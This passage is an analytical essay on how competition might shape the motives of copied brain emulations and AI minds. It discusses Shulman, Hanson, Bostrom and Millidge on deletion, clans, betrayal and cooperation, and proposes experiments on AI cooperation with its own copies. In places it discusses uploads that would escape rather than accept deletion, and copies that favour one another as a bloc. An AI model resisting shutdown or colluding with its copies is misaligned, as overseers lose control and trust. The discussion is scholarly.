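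These experiments support keeping a connected train of thought in one mind and dividing easily separated work among several. With a fixed budget, the single agent is in effect the larger mind, because it has all the computation and sees everything. But nearly all of these teams communicated in text, which makes m high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing internal activity directly, as LatentMAS does, could change their results. Agents with such links might lose much less when they divide a sequential task, so the best boundary for a mind could move outwards. They would still have to take dependent steps in order, even if they shared every thought instantly.

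## Which motives competition would favour in copied and merged minds

How well the parts of a large mind work together depends partly on what each part wants. Two copies of a person who likes to be in charge will argue about who gives the orders, however fast the link between them is. Human motives, like human attention and memory, arose under limits. A person has one body and one life, reproduces slowly, and has thoughts that nobody else can read.

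| Limit on people | Motives it helps to explain | What changes for copyable minds |
|---|---|---|
| One life | Fear of death | Other copies survive |
| One body | Hunger, fear of injury | A copy needs computing power instead of food and can return to a saved state |
| Slow reproduction | Sexual desire, love of children | A new copy is an adult that can start work at once |
| Minds that others cannot read | Showing off, concern for reputation, anger at cheats | Others may be able to inspect a copy's mind or test an identical one |

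Removing a limit of the brain does not remove the motives that evolved under it. Somebody who fears death before uploading will fear it afterwards, because the copy includes the fear. The fear would fade from the population only if uploads stopped fearing death on their own, if engineers edited the fear out, or if uploads without it made more copies of themselves than uploads with it.

Selection of this kind could be fast. Suppose that one upload in a hundred has a disposition that lets it leave 5% more copies per generation than the others. The odds in favour of its type grow by a factor of 1.05 each time, so going from 1% of the population to 99% takes

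ln(99 × 99) / ln 1.05 ≈ 188 generations.

That is about 4,700 years at 25 years per human generation, or about six months at one generation a day, which is possible on Bostrom's estimate of how fast uploads could multiply.

### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called such a group a superorganism, a word biologists use for colonies of social insects.

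Most of the gains come from being able to delete copies that do not object. A firm could then restore an upload's most productive saved state for every short task. For a longer job, the firm could save the upload again after it has learned the background, then copy that version for the remaining subtasks. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. An upload that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

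Deleting copies also helps employers keep their workers loyal. Employers can put copies of a saved upload through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests before they trust it. Because later experience might still change a copy's values, they use each copy briefly, then delete it and start a fresh one. Loyalty also helps protect trade secrets. A company that trains a better worker would find it hard to stop that worker from making unlicensed copies of itself, but members of a superorganism would not want to make such copies.

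Shulman notes that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion, so engineers may not need to rewrite anyone's values first. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological continuity (the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person's life), not personal identity. On a view like this, deleting a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman points out, the question was about a single successor, not two copies alive at once. People without any unusual theory of identity might also accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

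Even a selfish upload has a reason to make its copies less selfish. If A is about to become B and C, and cares about both equally, A gets the best result if B and C also care about each other.

Selection would favour the same attitude. By Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology, a tendency to help relatives spreads when

r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to them, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how likely they are to share the tendency through common descent. For full siblings r is ½, so dying to save two of them only breaks even. For exact copies r is 1, so dying pays whenever the other copies gain more than one life is worth.

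Even a small advantage in earnings would spread quickly among uploads that copy freely, so Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market, and countries that ban them to fall behind countries that don't. Superorganisms might also be more willing to strike first in a war. He imagines two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. People who value their own lives would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses in about 3.3 doublings (log₂10), which would take roughly ten weeks if it doubled every three weeks.

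### Spurs and clans

Hanson also expects copies to accept short lives. In *The Age of Em*, temporary copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An upload makes a spur at the start of the working day, often for a task of about an hour, and the spur retires or ends by the end of the day. Hanson estimates that this saves a factor of two or three. Avoiding rest would be enough to explain a saving of this size, because an upload that works 12 hours a day needs two hours of computing for every hour of work, and one that works eight hours needs three. The drawback is that the original learns nothing from the spur's task.

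Hanson says uploads would see a spur's end as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, equates ending with dying. A spur starts with the original's opinion about this, but it has much more at stake.

Retirement might make the arrangement easier to accept. The blog Computational Complexity (2016) describes Hanson's spurs as working for as little as a few minutes and then enjoying a long retirement on slower hardware. Since the computing needed is roughly proportional to speed, 100 hours of retirement at a thousandth of normal speed would need only about a tenth as much computing as an hour's task at normal speed. But the retired copy would experience those 100 hours as six minutes.

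Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects members to trust their clan more than people now trust their families, and he expects clans to borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages as units. Clans would avoid making their members compete with one another. They would also cause problems, including favouritism strong enough to make expert advice unreliable and shifting political alliances that waste effort on lobbying. Copying also adds a new fear, that a thief could steal a mind and torture or enslave it.

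Hanson disagrees with Shulman about how far this solidarity would extend. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies adapting to different jobs may come to want different things, and that finding and correcting these differences takes effort. Replacing them all with fresh copies of one mind would solve this, but the mind that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. Human evolution has also long favoured people who fit into loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further might make minds less agile. Species and organisations tend to share values closely on a small scale, as within one firm, and much less on a large one.

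He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains. An upload could agree before being copied that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Uploads that accept such terms peacefully would multiply without needing to be devoted to a superorganism.

This reply is convincing on the question of size. Shulman shows why a firm might want copies that accept deletion, but that does not require loyalty on the scale of a civilisation. Hanson's case for contracts is weaker, because a contract is hardest to enforce when keeping it means death, and the copy that has to keep it is not quite the same person as the one who signed.

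### What copying changes by itself

Minds with identical motives can still have conflicting interests. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the last seat in a lifeboat for themselves. As a commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out, uploads that all believe the individual comes first would gain little from sharing that value.

The same problem affects larger groups. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson, who showed why self-interested people often fail to provide things that benefit everyone. Suppose that 100 copies can each give up 1 unit to produce 3 units, which the group shares equally. Each contribution leaves the group 2 units better off, but the contributor gets back only 0.03 units. A selfish copy that considers only the effects of its own choice will not contribute.

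Exact copies do have one advantage over other selfish agents, because they are likely to reason in the same way. Each copy is 2 units better off if they all contribute than if they all refuse, so a copy might contribute because it expects the others to decide as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to contribute, since one copy's choice does not cause the others'. The reason also becomes weaker as the copies learn different things.

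Sotala adds that self-preservation is useful for nearly any goal, because a mind has to exist to pursue one. Copying weakens this reason if the goal is something like curing a disease, since a copy with the same goal can carry on, but not if the goal is "I survive", which another copy cannot achieve on the first one's behalf.

| Change in motives | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Copies begin with the same aims and loyalties | Copying |
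| The survival of other copies makes deletion less harmful to a shared project | Copying, and a goal that is not about oneself |
| Uploads regard deletion as forgetting | Copying people who already think this way, or persuading others |
| Most uploads accept deletion | Selection, if accepting it pays |
| Copies care about one another as much as about themselves | Training, editing or selection |
| No upload ever feels bored | Editing, or restarting from rested copies |

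Selection could change the population greatly even if nobody edited the minds. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each copied from a single person, which is roughly one in eight million people alive today. A critic of his book, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why the people copied would not mostly be the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson does expect workaholics, but also expects them to be smart, extraverted and often married. The critic's point seems strongest for routine work, since an employer who needs a negotiator or an inventor may have to accept somebody more difficult.

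AI models would allow a cleaner test of what copying does by itself. Researchers could have a model play sharing games with an exact copy, a copy that has had separate training, and an unrelated model of similar ability, while varying what the model is told about its partner. A model trained to be helpful may cooperate with everyone, so researchers would need to compare its cooperation across partners. If cooperation rose only when the model was told, correctly, that its partner was a copy, that would suggest it was reasoning about the likeness. An equal rise with unrelated models falsely described as copies would show that the description was enough.

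### Work without enjoyment

Shulman's and Hanson's uploads keep their human minds, but Bostrom considers two ways competition could remove what makes such minds worth having. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", the scenario that contains his conjecture, uploads hand over so many functions that no conscious mind may remain. He does not think complexity guarantees moral worth. A large company is highly complex, but people generally assume that it feels no pleasure or pain beyond what its employees feel. But a surgeon who removes a faulty module from a brain harms nobody if the rest then works better.

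In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but have little to enjoy. People value humour, love, games, art, sport, friendship and food for their own sake. The dispositions behind these pleasures helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in a different economy. The fittest life there might consist of repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

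Hanson describes a milder version of this. His uploads work about 12 hours a day for wages near subsistence and spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. He thinks they might be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, because brains are too complex to redesign. The longest-lasting features would be those that support social life and those that people share with most other mammals.

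Evolution has often preserved apparently useless activities because they work as signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it is hard to fake. Play, art and even consciousness might survive for the same reason, as evidence of other abilities. Bostrom gives three grounds for doubting this:

- Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without sex.
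- Better ways of proving one's qualities may replace display. A bank already prefers account statements to an expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.
- Some costly displays have no value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest competed for prestige by destroying large amounts of property in public.

Suppose convincing others of one's ability brings a benefit of 20 units, and a display of ability takes effort equal to 10 units for able people and 30 for everybody else. The display works as a signal because only able people gain from making it. If an audit gives the same proof for 1 unit of effort, an able person who still chooses the display ends up 9 units worse off. Competition would gradually remove people who do this, unless they enjoy the display enough to accept the loss. Hanson likewise expects uploads to show off less than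 people do, partly because they know one another better.

Auditing works best for qualities that an inspector knows how to measure. A scan might not reveal inventiveness or good judgement, so an employer might still want to see what a candidate can do. Candidates would then still demonstrate their skills, but they might not enjoy doing so.

### Whether the same motives could evolve again

In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge argued that harsh competition need not destroy motives such as affection and curiosity. Such competition made our ancestors affectionate, curious and angry at cheats. Affection holds together allies who help each other in trouble. Curiosity and play make a learner explore. Anger leads people to punish those who break agreements, and envy leads them to resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then develop teachable ideals such as honour and justice, which help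 larger groups to cooperate. If these motives solve problems that any group of competitors faces, competing AI systems might develop them too.

Millidge also doubts that competition would make every mind alike. Many kinds of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and no organism with limited energy can be best at everything. This is a good reason to expect variety among minds, but it does not show that anything like affection will survive.

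He lists six conditions under which cooperative values evolve:

1. Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
2. They can gain by dealing with one another.
3. Cheating is possible, so that motives which discourage it have a use.
4. They meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
5. They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
6. They have limited computing power, and so rely on general rules such as "do not steal" instead of working out the best move each time.

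The value of repeated meetings is easy to calculate. Suppose that two agents earn 3 each when both cooperate and 1 each when neither does, while an agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5. Cheating brings in 2 extra now, but it loses 2 at every later meeting if the partner never cooperates again. If there is always a probability δ of another meeting, the expected number of later meetings is δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

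2δ/(1 − δ) > 2,

which means when δ is above one half. In a single meeting, cheating always pays.

Millidge concedes that advanced minds might not meet his conditions. One agent could become stronger than all the others combined. Agents that each care about a single thing, such as paperclips, would find less to trade than people do. An agent with enough computing power could also cooperate without having values in the ordinary sense, because it could keep calculating the best moment to betray its partners, even if it always concluded that it never should.

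Mind-reading could remove the need for anger and reputation. Suppose that a partner detects an intention to cheat with probability d and then refuses to cooperate. Cheating now earns, on average,

5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d,

which is less than the 3 from honesty if d is above one half. Honesty then pays even between strangers who will never meet again. Hanson thinks that uploads could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, so this is not only a possibility for artificial designs. Millidge thinks that perfect monitoring might produce far more cooperation and make many human values disappear, and he adds that this may be a good thing.

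Merging would have a similar effect. Two agents that merged might keep a weighted mixture of their goals, but they would no longer need affection to hold them together or anger to keep each other honest. The conditions therefore seem to require an intermediate bandwidth, enough for agents to reach agreements but not enough to read one another's minds or merge.

Critics of Millidge's argument object that cooperation can come from very different motives. A person may help a friend out of affection, out of a habit that has worked so far, or after calculating that helping is in their interest. People drop a habit once it stops being useful, and a calculating ally changes sides as soon as doing so benefits it more. Affection is valuable partly because it does not depend on usefulness in this way. If competitors can plan well, competition may favour the helpful behaviour without favouring the affection.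 A good enough planner does not need curiosity either, because it can work out when exploring is worthwhile.

Copying strengthens the objection, because an agent that acquires more hardware can fill it with copies of itself and has less need to win over allies. Even if machines became fond of one another, their fondness might not extend to people, just as human affection has done little to help most of the animals that people eat.

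The objection gives strong reason to doubt that these particular feelings would return, but weaker reason to think that calculation would replace them completely. Planning far ahead remains difficult for any realistic computer, so even a capable agent may need general rules. Partners who can read minds may also prefer an agent who would stay loyal even when betrayal would benefit it, so sincere loyalty could have an advantage over calculation. But an engineered commitment could provide the same assurance without any feeling, and Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might use mind-scanning and control of motivation to bind themselves permanently to an alliance.

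### Being outcompeted and losing a share

A motive can also survive without helping its owner at work. Parents who hire a guard for their children do not need the guard to love them. Similarly, minds that value music could own efficient machines that have no interest in it, and spend the income on music. Even if these minds could not earn a wage themselves, their values would still shape the world for as long as they kept their property.

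Bostrom's distinction between dying out and holding a shrinking share matters here. Suppose that the music lovers start with 99 units of wealth that grow by 2% a year, and their rivals start with 1 unit that grows by 3%. The two groups become equal after

ln 99 / (ln 1.03 − ln 1.02) ≈ 471 years.

By then the music lovers' share has fallen from 99% to 50%, but they are more than 11,000 times as rich as they were. They can lose share without becoming worse off only while there is room to grow, because after that one group can expand only at the other's expense. Bostrom considers even a peaceful decline a disaster, since the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

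A mind that wants music need not grow more slowly than one that wants paperclips, because both can invest everything now and spend it later. A goal becomes a handicap if it rules out useful methods. Minds that refuse to lie, take time to reflect or protect vulnerable people may lose ground to others that do none of these things. They may also lose to rivals that value expansion for its own sake and so never stop to spend. Rivals can agree to end an arms race that makes them all poorer, but one that wants the expansion itself has no reason to sign.

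Bostrom gives three reasons why leaving the matter to individual choice might fail even if most minds valued enjoyment. More productive rivals might steal their property or influence the law. Their values might change. And each might rely on the others to pay for preserving such minds, as Olson's argument would predict. Copying offers some protection against changing values. Before altering its own mind, an upload could make a copy and give that copy the power to reverse any change the original would not have approved.

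Shulman thinks that copies could also enforce agreements between rivals. Each side would contribute members to joint inspection teams and regularly restore them to a saved state, so that the inspectors could not use what they had seen against the other side. Competition might then favour minds that could end the competition. But a police force of copies whose loyalties never change could serve any government, and Shulman warns that the result might be a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.
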